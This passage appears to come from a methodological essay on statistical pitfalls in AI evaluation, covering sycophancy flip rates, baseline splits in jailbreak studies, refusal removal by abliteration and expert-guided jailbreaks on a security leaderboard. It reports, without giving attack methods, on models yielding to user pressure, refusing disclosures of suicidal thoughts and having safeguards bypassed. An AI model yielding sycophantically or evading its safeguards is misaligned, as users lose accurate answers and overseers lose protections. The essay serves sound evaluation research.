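For the model that ignores the user, both shares are 30% for initially right answers and 70% for initially wrong ones, so the effect is zero in each group. The control removes changes caused by random sampling, the second request or its format. It also accounts for a lucky or unlucky first answer, because both conditions use the same first answer.

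Models differ in how often they change their answers without pushback. A model that can see its earlier answer often sticks to it. On difficult arithmetic, where independently sampled answers would have disagreed 27% to 41% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash changed at most 1.1% of their answers without pushback. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26%. A raw flip rate would count all of those changes as sycophancy.

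A matched control can't show why pushback changes an answer. Suppose the imaginary model changes its answer only 5% of the time when asked to restate it, but draws a fresh answer after any objection. The objection would then cause the rate of changes to rise by 25 percentage points among right answers and 65 among wrong ones, regardless of what the user said.

Something similar seems to happen in real models. When Huang and Zhang replayed an answer that a model gave in only a minority of its draws, the model usually returned to its majority answer after pushback. In nine of ten models, this happened 32.5 to 76.8 points more often under a fairly confident opposing opinion, and the exact wording of the pushback made little difference. They conclude that flips from such answers mostly reflect a return to the model's usual distribution. A wrong answer to a question that a model usually gets right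 is also a minority answer, so a high correction rate may show only that pushback makes the model answer afresh.

To separate this from an effect of truth, Huang and Zhang tested arithmetic questions that a model usually got right and others it usually got wrong. For each kind, they subtracted the effect of pushback on right answers from its effect on wrong answers, then averaged the two differences. If a model simply samples a new answer, it changes 70% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones on questions it gets right 70% of the time. These rates are reversed on questions it gets right 30% of the time. The differences are therefore +40 and −40 percentage points, which average to zero. The method works only if being a minority answer has the same influence on both kinds of question.

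Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both changed many answers under pushback. For Sonnet, the average was +51.1 points under a fairly confident opposing opinion, meaning it changed wrong answers much more often than right ones. The share of its replies with visible calculations also rose from 15% to between 70% and 91% under most kinds of polite pushback. For Haiku, the average was −16.5 points, meaning it gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones, and it usually switched without showing any work.

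The kind of pushback also matters. On 240 moral judgements, the ranking of ten models when the user stated the opposite opinion was almost unrelated to their ranking when the user merely disputed the answer (average rank correlation −0.01). GPT-5 mini changed its answer 38.1 points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion, but only 4.7 points more often when the user said the answer didn't seem right. For Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13.1 and 21.7 points.

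### Larger effects near the decision boundary

Huang and Zhang also grouped the moral questions by how evenly a model's own answers divided. They asked each question 21 times and calculated

u = 1 − |2p − 1|,

where p is the share of answers on one side. If all 21 agree, u is 0, and an even split would give 1. They counted an item as near the model's decision boundary when at least four of the 21 answers were on the minority side.

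Across ten models, an opposing opinion had a 39.7-point larger effect on items near the boundary than on items where all 21 answers agreed. For a mild dispute, the difference was 36.5 points. For Claude Sonnet 5, an opposing opinion increased answer changes by 91.7 points on its ten near-boundary items, by 17.5 on items with unanimous answers, and by 25.5 overall. Claude Opus 5 showed no detectable effect on any set of items.

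Regression to the mean can't easily explain this pattern, because the effect is measured in separate replays, and the pressure and control conditions start from the same answer. The pattern helps predict where pushback will change the most answers. It also shows why the average effect depends on the benchmark's mix of items. Most items had unanimous answers. The effect on each of these items was smaller, but together they contributed 53% to 61% of the total effect in the three models most affected by opinions.

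This result doesn't establish that uncertainty makes a model more deferential, because the same push on the log-odds scale would change more answers near the boundary. Unanimous answers don't prove certainty, since 21 agreeing draws are compatible with up to a 13% chance of a different answer. Huang and Zhang make no claim about internal mechanisms, and their arithmetic test had too few unanimous items to check whether the same pattern appears there.

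### Splits made for a stated purpose

Some researchers split by the first answer because they want different behaviour in the two groups. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, distinguish unsupported yielding, in which a model abandons a right answer without new evidence, from rational updating, in which it corrects a wrong answer when given evidence. They challenged initially right answers by proposing a wrong one, and responded to initially wrong answers with a reference note. The fixed directions are appropriate here because the two rates measure different behaviours, and a good assistant should have a low yielding rate and a high updating rate.

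Ma and colleagues found that training a model to resist pressure often made it worse at using evidence. On a fact-checking dataset, such training lowered the rate at which Llama 3.1 8B yielded to pressure by 32.9 points, but it also lowered the rate at which the model updated on evidence by 48.9 to 53.7 points. A developer who measured only yielding would have missed the drop in updating.

The study would need a neutral second request for both groups to show that the challenge or the evidence caused the changes. Giving evidence to the initially right group and unsupported pressure to the initially wrong group would also help separate the effect of the message type from that of the question type. Comparisons before and after training have another problem, because the study groups questions by each model's own first answers. Training changed first-answer accuracy by as much as 8.5 points in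 either direction, so the two rates may cover different questions before and after. Using the original model's first answers to define the groups for both versions would keep the questions the same.

One of their comparisons avoids these difficulties. For the same set of questions that a model first answered wrong, they presented the same evidence either as a reference note or as the user's own claim. Presenting it as the user's claim lowered average updating in all four models, for example from 60.7% to 53.9% in Llama 3.1 8B. Since only the presentation differed, the choice of questions can't explain the drop.

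Other researchers want to study only questions that a model can answer. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) uses 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the comparison first answered correctly, so differences in initial accuracy don't change which questions each model gets. Using temperature 0 also removes most sampling noise. But every changed answer still counts as a loss, and a model that only narrowly favored the correct answer might change it after any new message. Asking again without challenging the answer would show how often that happens.

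Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, used a stricter test of whether a model knows an answer. The model had to choose the right option, then keep favouring the right content when they swapped its letter with each of the other three, and again when they swapped the text instead. A model choosing at random would pass all seven checks on about one in 256 questions, if its choices were independent. Unlike repeating the same prompt, this test excludes models that merely remember or prefer a letter.

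Chen and colleagues then kept only questions on which a wrong opinion from the user changed the model's answer, and used the opinion that changed it most. This makes sense for studying what happens inside a model when its answer flips, but it can't show how often flips occur, because every question in the final set produced one. The selection also meant that accuracy started at zero under pressure and at 100% without it. When they disabled parts of the model that seemed to carry the user's opinion, the first figure could only rise and the second could only fall. They found a large rise and a small fall, which suggests that those parts matter. Disabling the same number of other parts would show how much any disturbance raises accuracy on these questions. Testing questions that passed the knowledge test but didn't flip would show whether the same parts behave differently when the model keeps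 its answer.

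## What a baseline split can say about mechanism

If an intervention raises the ASR only on requests that the model refused at baseline, that does not by itself show that the intervention works by weakening refusal. The split identifies which requests the intervention affects, but several quite different explanations of why it affects them predict the same pattern.

### Three models with the same signs

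We consider three accounts of how the intervention works, using the benchmark whose true success rates follow a Beta(1/2, 1/2) distribution, with one baseline trial per request.

In the first case, the intervention does nothing, and some requests are in the refused group by chance. In the second, the intervention adds 2 to the log-odds of success on every request, whatever caused the earlier failures. In the third, the model succeeds on every request it doesn't refuse, and the intervention overcomes 24% of refusals and changes nothing else.

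The first two columns of figures give the change that a single-trial split would show. The other three give the real change for requests with a known baseline.

| Account | Refused at baseline | Answered at baseline | True baseline 5% | True baseline 50% | True baseline 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect, noisy grouping | +25 | −25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Same log-odds shift everywhere | +53 | −7 | +23 | +38 | +4 |
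| Refusal step only | +43 | −19 | +23 | +12 | +1 |

All three accounts predict a rise among the refused requests and no rise among the answered ones. The predicted sizes of the rise differ, but they do little to distinguish the accounts unless the evaluator knows how strong the intervention is. For example, a uniform shift of 1.3 instead of 2 would also produce a rise of 43 points in the refused group.

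A baseline split is evidence for one mechanism over another only if its result was more probable in advance under the first, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures the strength of that evidence. The observed signs were almost certain under each account here, so the ratio is about 1 and the evaluator should be no more confident in the refusal account than before.

### Conditions for inferring a mechanism

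Political scientists often make the same inference. *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects and Causal Mechanisms* (Fu and Slough, 2024) reviewed a year of articles in three leading journals. Of the 125 that reported different effects in different subgroups, 82% treated the differences as evidence about how the treatment worked.

Fu and Slough show that inferring a mechanism from a difference in treatment effects between groups requires two conditions. The grouping variable must not alter the treatment's effect by any route other than the proposed mechanism, and the outcome must be something the mechanism acts on directly, or a linear rescaling of it. If both hold, a difference shows that the mechanism is active for at least some people. Finding no difference doesn't rule the mechanism out, because it may affect everyone equally.

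Baseline splits in jailbreak studies usually fail both conditions. A low baseline may come from refusal, lack of knowledge, a misread prompt or a judge's error, and the intervention could act on any of these. The outcome is also a yes-or-no verdict, which at best indirectly measures the model's disposition to comply.

Fu and Slough give an example in which a yes-or-no outcome makes a subgroup difference misleading. People vote if the sum of two motives is at least zero. The first motive follows a standard normal distribution across people, and a campaign doubles it, whether it is positive or negative. The second is 1 for some people and 0 for the rest, and the campaign doesn't change it. Turnout is 50% with or without the campaign among people who lack the second motive, but the campaign lowers it from 84% to 69% among those who have it. A researcher who split the sample by the second motive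 would find a 15-point difference in the campaign's effect and might well conclude that the campaign had worked through that motive.

They also ran simulations based on US survey data, with a yes-or-no question about greenhouse gas regulation. For some effect sizes, a difference between political parties was easier to detect when the treatment had moved both parties' underlying attitudes equally than when it had moved them unequally.

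### The shape of the effect

Fresh baseline trials can rule out the first account. In the SkillsBench logs, most of the losses among selected cells disappeared on held-out trials, though some remained. But fresh trials can't distinguish between the other two accounts, since both describe real effects.

Measuring the effect across the whole range of baselines can distinguish between two accounts of how an intervention works. A uniform shift in log-odds has its largest effect in the middle of the range, whereas an intervention that overcomes a fixed share of refusals has its largest effect at the bottom, with a gain that shrinks linearly as the baseline rises. The two accounts predict the same effect at a baseline of 5% but differ by 26 percentage points at 50%, so an evaluator who tested only requests with very low baselines could not tell them apart.

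This test can reject a particular version of the refusal account, but not the general idea that the intervention weakens refusal. Suppose the intervention lowers the log-odds of refusing by 2 on every request, and the model still succeeds whenever it doesn't refuse. The predicted gains from baselines of 5%, 50% and 95% are then +23, +38 and +4 percentage points, the same as for the uniform shift. The general idea doesn't predict a particular pattern of gains until someone specifies how much refusal weakens at each baseline, and an evaluator who specifies this after seeing the results can fit almost any curve.

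### Requests the model cannot answer

Requests that fail for different reasons give a sharper comparison. For example, two requests could each have a baseline success rate of 5%. The model refuses the first 95% of the time and otherwise always answers it well. It never refuses the second, but lacks the knowledge to answer it reliably and succeeds only once in 20 attempts. If the intervention overcomes 24% of refusals, the first request gains about 23 points and the second gains nothing. If it instead adds 2 to the log-odds of success on every request, both gain about 23 points.

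A baseline split puts both requests in the low group and averages their results, which hides the one comparison that could settle the question. To separate them, evaluators need a measure of the model's ability that doesn't come from the same trials. They could use results from a version of the model without refusal training, like the one Souly and colleagues tested, or a rating of each request's technical difficulty made before the study.

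### Tasks with nothing to refuse

An intervention that only weakens refusal should have no effect on tasks that the model never refuses. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, tested this by comparing two open-weight models, from the Gemma and Qwen families, with altered versions from which a third party had removed refusal. The models used a fixed set of briefings to predict whether each of 60 Polish shares would rise or fall in the coming week. The original models made all 10,800 predictions without refusing, yet the altered versions predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen.

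Removing refusal had therefore changed something else as well. The altered Gemma expressed slightly less confidence than the original and the altered Qwen expressed more, so the change doesn't look like a general loss of inhibition. These results don't show how much of the alteration's effect on harmful requests comes from refusal, but an evaluator can't attribute all of it to refusal merely because refusal was the target.

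Harmless tasks can also expose ordinary technical faults. Fafuła discarded and repeated one set of runs because the altered Gemma came with a template that garbled the prompt. In a jailbreak benchmark, a fault like that could be mistaken for an effect on refusal.

### Changing the proposed cause

The most direct test of a proposed internal cause is to change it and see whether the behaviour changes too. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) did this for models that refuse to engage when people disclose suicidal thoughts. For each of two small models, they gathered every disclosure the model had refused at baseline and about as many that it had engaged with.

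Goel and colleagues then ran the unmodified models again. Consistent models would have refused about half of these disclosures, but these models refused 30% to 40%, depending on the model and dataset. Measured against the original labels, an intervention that did nothing would have appeared to reduce refusals by 10 to 20 percentage points. They avoided this error by using the new responses as their baseline.

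A previously identified pattern of internal activity distinguishes ordinary harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppressing it in Llama 3.1 8B reduced refusals of the disclosures to at most 0.7% in all three datasets. Suppressing a random pattern instead left refusals at 29% to 35%. This is good evidence that the first pattern contributes to refusal.

An intervention that lowers refusal may not work through this pattern. Adding clinician-written guidance to the prompt also made both models refuse less and weakened the pattern. Goel and colleagues weakened the pattern by the same amount without the guidance, then reversed the weakening with the guidance in place. For Phi-4-mini on Reddit posts, the weakening alone cut refusals from 35.3% to 15.2%, and the reversal raised them from 1.7% to 10.5%. Random changes of the same size did not reproduce these effects. For Llama, random changes reduced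 refusals about as much as the targeted one did, and the reversal restored none. The proposed explanation therefore has good support only for Phi-4-mini. Even for that model, it is unclear how much the weakening contributed, because the reversal restored about a quarter of the refusals that guidance had removed on Reddit posts but more than all of them in the other two datasets.

Weaker refusal also didn't explain why guidance made the responses better. Guidance lowered the share of Phi-4-mini's responses with a flagged problem, such as inaccurate information, from 44.7% to 2.9%. Suppressing the refusal pattern raised that share to 71.4%.

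Two internal causes can also produce similar results on one test and different results on another. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that Llama 3 refused up to 94% of harmless instructions when researchers strengthened its internal representation of harmfulness, and up to 100% when they strengthened its representation of refusal. Judging by refusal rates alone, one would infer a single cause, but the two changes had opposite effects on another task the researchers designed.

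An intervention may also alter both the proposed cause and refusal. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) examines the effect of suppressing neurons linked to a model's remarks that it is being tested. In one model, 18 of 19 words typical of such remarks were also more common in reasoning that ended in refusal. A fall in refusals might therefore come from less suspicion of a test or from direct damage to refusal. To help separate the two, the study adds a third condition in which the intervention preserves the component associated with refusal.

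### Expert guidance on the AI Security Leaderboard

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) base a claim about mechanism on whole models and subjects instead of single requests. For FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, they tested four models current in July 2026 against 1,000 attacks assembled at random from a pool of known techniques and 500 that an experienced tester assembled from the same pool. Random search is the baseline, and expert guidance is the intervention.

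Timm and colleagues report that guidance generally raised the ASR most where safeguards were already weakest against random search. For the two vulnerable models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the success rates of guided attacks and random search had a rank correlation of 0.93 across ten combinations of model and subject. They conclude that expertise amplifies existing weaknesses instead of finding new ones. FAR.AI's summary for general readers, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), also describes experts as sharpening weak points.

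Neither regression to the mean nor a ceiling effect can explain this pattern, because both make gains look larger where the baseline is low, and here the gains were larger where it was high. A uniform shift in log-odds could explain it, because all the baselines were in the lower part of the logistic curve, where the same shift produces a larger gain from a higher baseline. The number of attacks that worked on at least 75% of the requests in some subject allows a rough check of this explanation.

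| | Random attacks that worked | Expert attacks that worked | Gain in points | Ratio | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 (6.3%) | 385 of 500 (77.0%) | 70.7 | 12 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 (1.8%) | 231 of 500 (46.2%) | 44.4 | 26 | 3.8 |

Guidance helped more against the weaker model when measured in percentage points, more against the stronger model when measured as a ratio, and about equally when measured in log-odds. So these counts are not evidence that expertise interacts with weak safeguards in any special way.

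The rank correlation doesn't show that experts exploited the same weaknesses either. It would also be high if experts had found new weaknesses in every model and subject, as long as the ten combinations stayed in roughly the same order. Comparing which individual requests each kind of attack succeeded on would be more informative. The test was also unlikely to reveal a new kind of weakness, because both sets of attacks used the same techniques.

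Some of the pattern across subjects could come from errors by the judge. In a check against human labels, the judge missed 11.4% of successful attacks in cybersecurity and 33.3% in biology. If guidance raised the true ASR from 10% to 50% in both subjects, the measured gain would be about 35 points in cybersecurity and 27 in biology, ignoring false alarms. Cybersecurity would also have the higher measured baseline, so the judge's errors alone would make guidance seem to help more where safeguards appeared weaker. These errors probably don't explain the difference between Grok and Gemini, since the judge's miss rates for Gemini and for an earlier version of Grok were similar.

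Expertise could help against strong safeguards even though no random or expert attack met the 75% standard against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. If one random attack in 100,000 worked on these models, a shift of 3.9 would raise the rate to about one in 2,000, and 500 expert attacks would still most likely all fail.

Requests counted as "refused at baseline" may also have been stopped by different safeguards. When Timm and colleagues sent the requests without any attack, filters blocked at least 97% of Gemini's biology requests before the model produced any text, but less than 3% in every other subject. An attack that persuades the model to comply may not get past a filter, and random search found no attack that met the 75% standard for Gemini in biology, although it did in the other four subjects. Subject was fixed in advance and the blocking was measured separately, so this is better evidence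 about mechanism than a split by failed requests would be. But it compares only five subjects, and the same measure predicts less well for Grok. Filters blocked 39% of Grok's chemistry requests, more than in any subject except biology, yet a reliable attack cost least to find in chemistry.

### What baseline splits are good for

Developers often don't need to know the mechanism. If expert attacks succeed far more often on one model or subject, a new defence can prevent the most harm there. Timm and colleagues found that expert attacks produced ten reliable jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, while the newer version did no better in the other subjects. That is enough for the developer to decide where to work next. Splitting individual requests by fresh baseline measurements can be useful in the same way.

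A description of one group in a baseline split applies only to that group. In *When Residualization Helps an Audit*, Weon and Kang (2026) studied automated scores that partly reward surface features such as length. They subtracted the part of each score that those features predicted, then examined the items that a predictor using only surface features had mislabeled. The adjusted scores often agreed better with the correct labels on those items, as expected, because surface features are misleading there by definition. Across the full datasets, agreement fell in every case where it had risen on the selected items, so Weon and Kang claim an improvement only for the selected group.

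They could say more about an experiment with computer code, in which they changed only the comments and ran the code to check whether it was correct. The adjustment reduced the effect of the comments by about 0.12 and changed the score gap between correct and faulty code by less than 0.01. Because they had changed the comments themselves, they knew that the comments caused the effect that the adjustment reduced.

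A baseline split can also test theories that predict the size of an effect, not just its direction. Grok's results and Gemini's baseline are enough to predict how many of the 500 expert attacks should work on Gemini. The prediction is 110 if guidance multiplies the success rate by a constant, 362 if it adds a constant number of percentage points, 379 if it closes a constant share of the gap to 100%, and 239 if it shifts the log-odds by a constant. The actual number was 231. The first three predictions miss by much more than the log-odds prediction, but its close match is partly luck, because Gemini's baseline rests on only 18 successes, and sampling error in that figure alone puts the prediction anywhere from about 180 to 300.

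One pair of models is weak evidence for a general rule, and even a constant shift would not show whether expert attacks weaken refusal, evade filters or are simply easier to understand. But the rule can be tested on new models, which FAR.AI plans to evaluate as they appear. If the rule holds and 0.2% of random attacks work on a new model, about 9% of expert attacks should work.

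## Designs that separate grouping from measurement

Evaluators can remove one large error by grouping items with some trials and measuring the effect with others. Other errors need their own remedies.

### A protocol

The team behind the invented study got its hypothesis from its 100 requests, so it can't test the hypothesis on those requests. It can still use them as a calibration split, data that evaluators use to define groups and thresholds but never to estimate the effect. For the test, the team needs 100 new requests, or held-out items, and could proceed as follows.

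1. State the estimand, which is the exact quantity the study will estimate, and its scale. Here it could be the change in ASR, in percentage points, among requests that the model usually answers, minus the change among requests that it usually refuses. The team should also say how small a difference it would treat as none.
2. Use the calibration split to choose the groups and the cutoff between them, to check the judge against human labels, and to estimate how many trials the study needs. Translations or rewordings of one request should stay on the same side of the split. Zhang and Long give similar advice in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* for results from the same task.
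3. Register the plan by putting a dated copy in a public archive before running the new requests.
4. Run each new request five times without the added paragraph, and use these trials only for grouping. A request could count as "usually answered" if at least three of the five trials succeed.
5. Run each request ten more times without the paragraph and ten times with it, and measure the effect from these held-out trials alone. Mix the order of the conditions, so that a server fault is unlikely to affect only one of them, and don't tell the judge which condition a response came from.
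6. Repeat the entire analysis with shuffled labels. For each request, pool all 25 responses, deal them out at random as grouping, baseline and intervention trials, and group the requests again. Over many shuffles, the difference between the groups should average zero.
7. Report the effect on all requests together, next to the size of each group and the effect in it.

Step 6 would have exposed the fault in the original design, where 24 requests gave different results in the two conditions. If the team randomly swaps the two results within each request, about 12 requests still change in each direction, and the difference between the groups falls between 51 and 59 points in about 98% of shuffles. The observed difference of 57 points is therefore typical of what that analysis produces when the condition labels are random. As with the SkillsBench logs, the shuffle can't show whether a real effect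 is equal in both groups.

Step 7 matters because nobody selects items for the overall average, so regression to the mean doesn't bias it. In the invented study, that average didn't change.

More grouping trials make the groups more distinct. If the new requests follow the same Beta distribution as before, one grouping trial produces groups whose true success rates average 17% and 60%, while five trials with a cutoff at three produce averages of 15% and 69%. Five trials are still too few to reuse safely as the baseline, because a useless paragraph would then appear to raise the ASR by 4 points in the low group and lower it by 10 in the high group. A team that can't run separate trials can use some of its baseline trials for grouping and the rest for measurement, then swap their roles and average the results, as in repeated split-sample estimation.

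### What each safeguard leaves untouched

Held-out items protect against choosing a hypothesis to fit the data. Suppose the team tests its hypothesis on 100 new requests but again runs each one once per condition. Because the team did not use the new requests to form its hypothesis, a pattern peculiar to the first 100 should disappear, but regression to the mean will remain. If the paragraph has no effect, the refused group should again appear to rise by about 17 points and the answered group to fall by about 40.

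Held-out trials remove that error. The team could run each request a second time without the paragraph and use the second trial as the baseline.

The next table compares the two designs when the groups are based on one baseline trial. It also shows the results if the paragraph is a working defence that subtracts 2 from the log-odds of success on every request.

| True effect of the paragraph | Trial used as the baseline | Refused group | Answered group |
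|---|---|---|---|
| None | The one that formed the groups | +17 points | −40 points |
| None | A fresh one | 0 | 0 |
| Log-odds fall by 2 | The one that formed the groups | +4 points | −72 points |
| Log-odds fall by 2 | A fresh one | −13 points | −33 points |

Without a fresh baseline, a defence that works on every request appears to make the refused group slightly worse. A fresh baseline corrects the direction, but the fall is still 20 points larger in the answered group. The refused group starts at 17%, so it can't fall by more than 17 points. The 20-point difference is real and would persist with any number of new trials or requests. It would help a developer decide where to use the paragraph, but it isn't evidence that the paragraph works differently on the two groups. To make a claim about mechanism, the team would need to choose another scale in step 1 or measure the effect across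 the whole range of baselines.

Registration stops researchers from choosing an analysis because they like its result, but a flawed analysis is still flawed after it is registered. If the team registered the original one-trial comparison, the expected difference would still be 57 points even if the paragraph were useless. With 100 requests the standard error is about 10 points, so the test would wrongly confirm the hypothesis almost every time, and a larger study would make the false result look even more certain.

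Researchers can still search for a result when they use fresh trials. If the team used them to compare 20 pairs of groups, about one comparison would pass a 5% significance test by chance. To avoid this, the team could register one comparison in advance or test the most promising one on new requests.

### Grouping without the model's own baseline

Evaluators don't need grouping trials if they sort items by something other than the tested model's results. The simplest choice is the topic or another feature that they record before the study. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared groups of this kind. The study put the same questions to six models directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that make several calls to a model and combine the results. In one scaffold, the model criticised its own first answer and could then revise it.

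That scaffold lowered safety scores by 0.8 points on average, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had registered as too small to matter. But it lowered scores by 7.6 points on BBQ, a test of social bias, and raised them by 4.1 points on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. The groups were fixed in advance and the scores moved in opposite directions, so neither regression to the mean nor the choice of scale can explain the contrast. The cause is unclear, however, because the two tests differ in subject, wording and much else. Grouping by topic also assumes that the judge is about equally accurate on every topic, an assumption that was false on the AI Security Leaderboard.

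Evaluators can group items by difficulty using results from a panel of other models. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) calls an item saturated if the three strongest models from the previous half-year all solved it, and measures newer models' capability on the remaining items. A new model's luck can't affect which items remain. If the panel is a poor predictor of which items are hard for the new model, the groups will be more alike, which tends to hide real differences rather than create false ones.

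Evaluators need fresh trials of the panel models to compare them with the new model. If three panel models each solve any item 90% of the time, all three succeed on about 73% of items. On the other 27%, each panel model's recorded success rate is only 63%, because evaluators keep only the items that at least one panel model failed. A new model that is no better would solve 90% of those items and seem to have improved by 27 points.

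Larger panels allow a finer measure of difficulty. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, used results from 29 to 82 models on each of six safety benchmarks. They modelled the chance of a safe response as

F(discrimination × (model's safety − item's difficulty)),

where F again converts log-odds into a probability and discrimination measures how sharply an item separates safer models from less safe ones. This assumes that a single trait called safety governs every response. Spagliardi and colleagues acknowledge that a model may resist direct harmful requests and still be vulnerable in other ways. They also warn that the estimated difficulties describe the panel and are not fixed properties of the items. On one benchmark, 67 of 77 models responded safely to more than 95% of items, so there were few failures from which to estimate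 how difficult most items were.

A hierarchical model avoids sorting items at all. It describes item i by

log-odds of success = αᵢ + βᵢ × t,

where t is 1 with the intervention and 0 without it. αᵢ is the item's baseline and βᵢ is the intervention's effect on it. The analyst assumes that both vary between items according to some distribution, usually a normal one, and estimates the averages, the spreads and the correlation between α and β. That correlation shows whether the effect depends on the baseline. Regression to the mean doesn't distort it if the assumptions hold, because the model attributes part of each extreme result to chance, much as the Beta formula does.

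The results depend more on the model's assumptions when there are few trials. With one trial per condition, the invented study reduces to four counts: 58, 12, 12 and 18. Because these must add up to 100, they provide only three independent numbers. The model has five unknowns (two averages, two spreads and a correlation), so any answer about the correlation would come from the analyst's assumptions.

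The model must also allow the effect to vary. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) gives each item its own baseline but the same effect in its basic example, and advises adding a separate effect for each item if the condition varies within items. Without these, the model can't detect an effect that depends on the item. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a UK AI Security Institute project, provides a Bayesian framework for fitting hierarchical models to AI evaluations. A Bayesian analyst must also choose prior distributions for the unknowns, and should check whether other reasonable priors change the answer.

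### How much data a subgroup claim needs

Zhang and Long estimated how large a loss SkillsBench could detect on one task. With 18 configurations and three trials per condition, the standard error of the average change is about 10 points, so a true loss must exceed about 24 points for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With ten trials per condition, the threshold falls to about 13 points. Both thresholds assume independent trials, a moderate pass rate and a one-sided 5% test.

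These thresholds also apply only if the researchers test one task. A Bonferroni correction for 83 tasks divides the 5% significance level by 83, which would raise the first threshold from 24 to about 39 points. The largest average loss in the logs was 13.6 points, so three trials per condition were unlikely to show whether a loss of that size was real.

Differences between groups are harder to detect than overall effects. Let V be the variance of an item's measured change. The average change over N items has variance V/N. If evaluators split the items into two equal groups, each group's average has variance 2V/N. The difference between the two averages has variance 4V/N, the sum of their variances, so its standard error is twice that of the overall effect. Evaluators therefore need four times as many items to measure the difference as precisely as the overall effect. If the difference is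 half as large as the overall effect, they need 16 times as many items to have the same chance of detecting it.

Gringras calculated that 500 responses per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about 5.8 points from a score of 90%. Under the same assumptions, a difference between two models' drops would have to be about 8 points to have the same chance of being detected.

Unequal groups make the problem worse. In the invented team's new study, five grouping trials would put about 73 requests in the low group and 27 in the high group. The next table gives the smallest effects the study would have an 80% chance of detecting with a two-sided 5% test.

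| Measuring trials per condition | Total responses | Overall change | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 14 points | 35 points |
| 3 | 1,100 | 8 points | 20 points |
| 10 | 2,500 | 4 points | 11 points |

These figures are based on the assumption that the paragraph has the same effect on every request in a group. If the true effects had a standard deviation of 20 points and the team wanted to generalize to similar requests outside the benchmark, it would need more requests to reliably detect a difference smaller than about 13 points, because even unlimited trials on the existing requests would not be enough.

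### A registered study that changed

Gringras registered hypotheses and an analysis plan on the Open Science Framework, a public archive, before collecting the data. Gringras predicted that scaffolds would not change scores on TruthfulQA, and because the plan was public, readers can see that this prediction failed. The paper also lists nine points on which the study departed from the plan, four of which Gringras later brought back into line with it.

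The most important remaining change was to the estimator. The plan specified a mixed model, in which each question has its own baseline, but Gringras used an ordinary logistic regression with standard errors that allow for repeated use of the same questions. A mixed model estimates the change in the log-odds of a safe response to a given question, while an ordinary regression estimates the change in the log-odds of the average probability across questions. These can differ considerably, as an earlier example showed. Gringras did not fit a matching mixed model, so readers can't tell whether the change affected the registered tests for interactions. It could not have affected the main finding, that the map-reduce scaffold lowered the average safety score by 7.3 points, because that figure comes directly from the proportions of safe responses.

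Gringras also added a sycophancy test after realising that the questions first chosen to measure sycophancy were about facts instead. On the new test, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, one of the study's largest contrasts. Picking the two most different models after seeing the results exaggerates the gap between them, but 35.6 points is about eight times the largest standard error that 500 independent questions per model would give. The test's format could still explain the gap, because map-reduce splits a question into parts for separate calls to the model, and most of those calls didn't include the answer options.

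The second phase of the study shows that registration doesn't by itself make a result confirmatory. Gringras separately registered hypotheses suggested by small exploratory tests with a sample of 50 per condition. The plan called for new questions, but all 600 questions also appeared in the main study. Gringras did not run the registered tests, presents the results as purely descriptive, and acknowledges that the exploratory tests make the hypotheses less of a genuine prediction.

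### Using held-out data more than once

Held-out data become less reliable each time someone uses them to make a decision. *Regimes* (Nakajima, 2026) describes a program that has a language model propose changes to an AI agent and keeps those that pass a test on held-out questions. In one run, on questions about long chat histories, a gain of 18 points on the questions used for tuning shrank to 4 points on the held-out ones.

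The program kept any change that didn't lower the held-out score, and a useless change will pass that test at least half the time. In four of five random splits of the questions, the final gain was between 5 and 10 points. In the fifth, the program accepted too many changes and gained only 1 point. Nakajima concludes that the threshold was too lenient and suggests a stricter one, along with a rule for stopping when progress levels off. The reported gains are probably somewhat too high, since they were measured on the same held-out questions the program used to decide which changes to keep.

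The invented benchmark illustrates the size of this error. Suppose a developer tries ten useless paragraphs on 100 requests with a true average ASR of 30%, running each request once with each paragraph. Each measured ASR has a standard error of about 3.5 points due to chance, so the lowest of the ten will be about 5 points too low on average. Rerunning the winning paragraph on the same requests would remove this error. But if the developer had kept rewording the paragraph to suit those requests, it might work on them and fail on others. Testing for that requires new requests, which the developer should keep for a single final test.

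### Reporting and checking a subgroup claim

Better reporting would make these errors easier to find. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and drew up a reporting checklist. It covers how evaluators separated pilot, tuning, evaluation and held-out data, what rules governed later changes, and how they will protect held-out items over time. It also includes floor and ceiling effects, subgroup comparisons chosen in advance, the smallest detectable effect and departures from the plan. Across 635 benchmarks, the median benchmark's public documentation supplied only 10.7% of the information in the part of the framework that Reuel and colleagues could check automatically.

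The checklist's questions about splits cover items, but not whether the trials that put an item in a subgroup also supplied its baseline. An evaluator could therefore answer every question and still report the invented study's 57 points. Evaluators would close this gap by reporting how many trials they used for grouping and how many for measurement.

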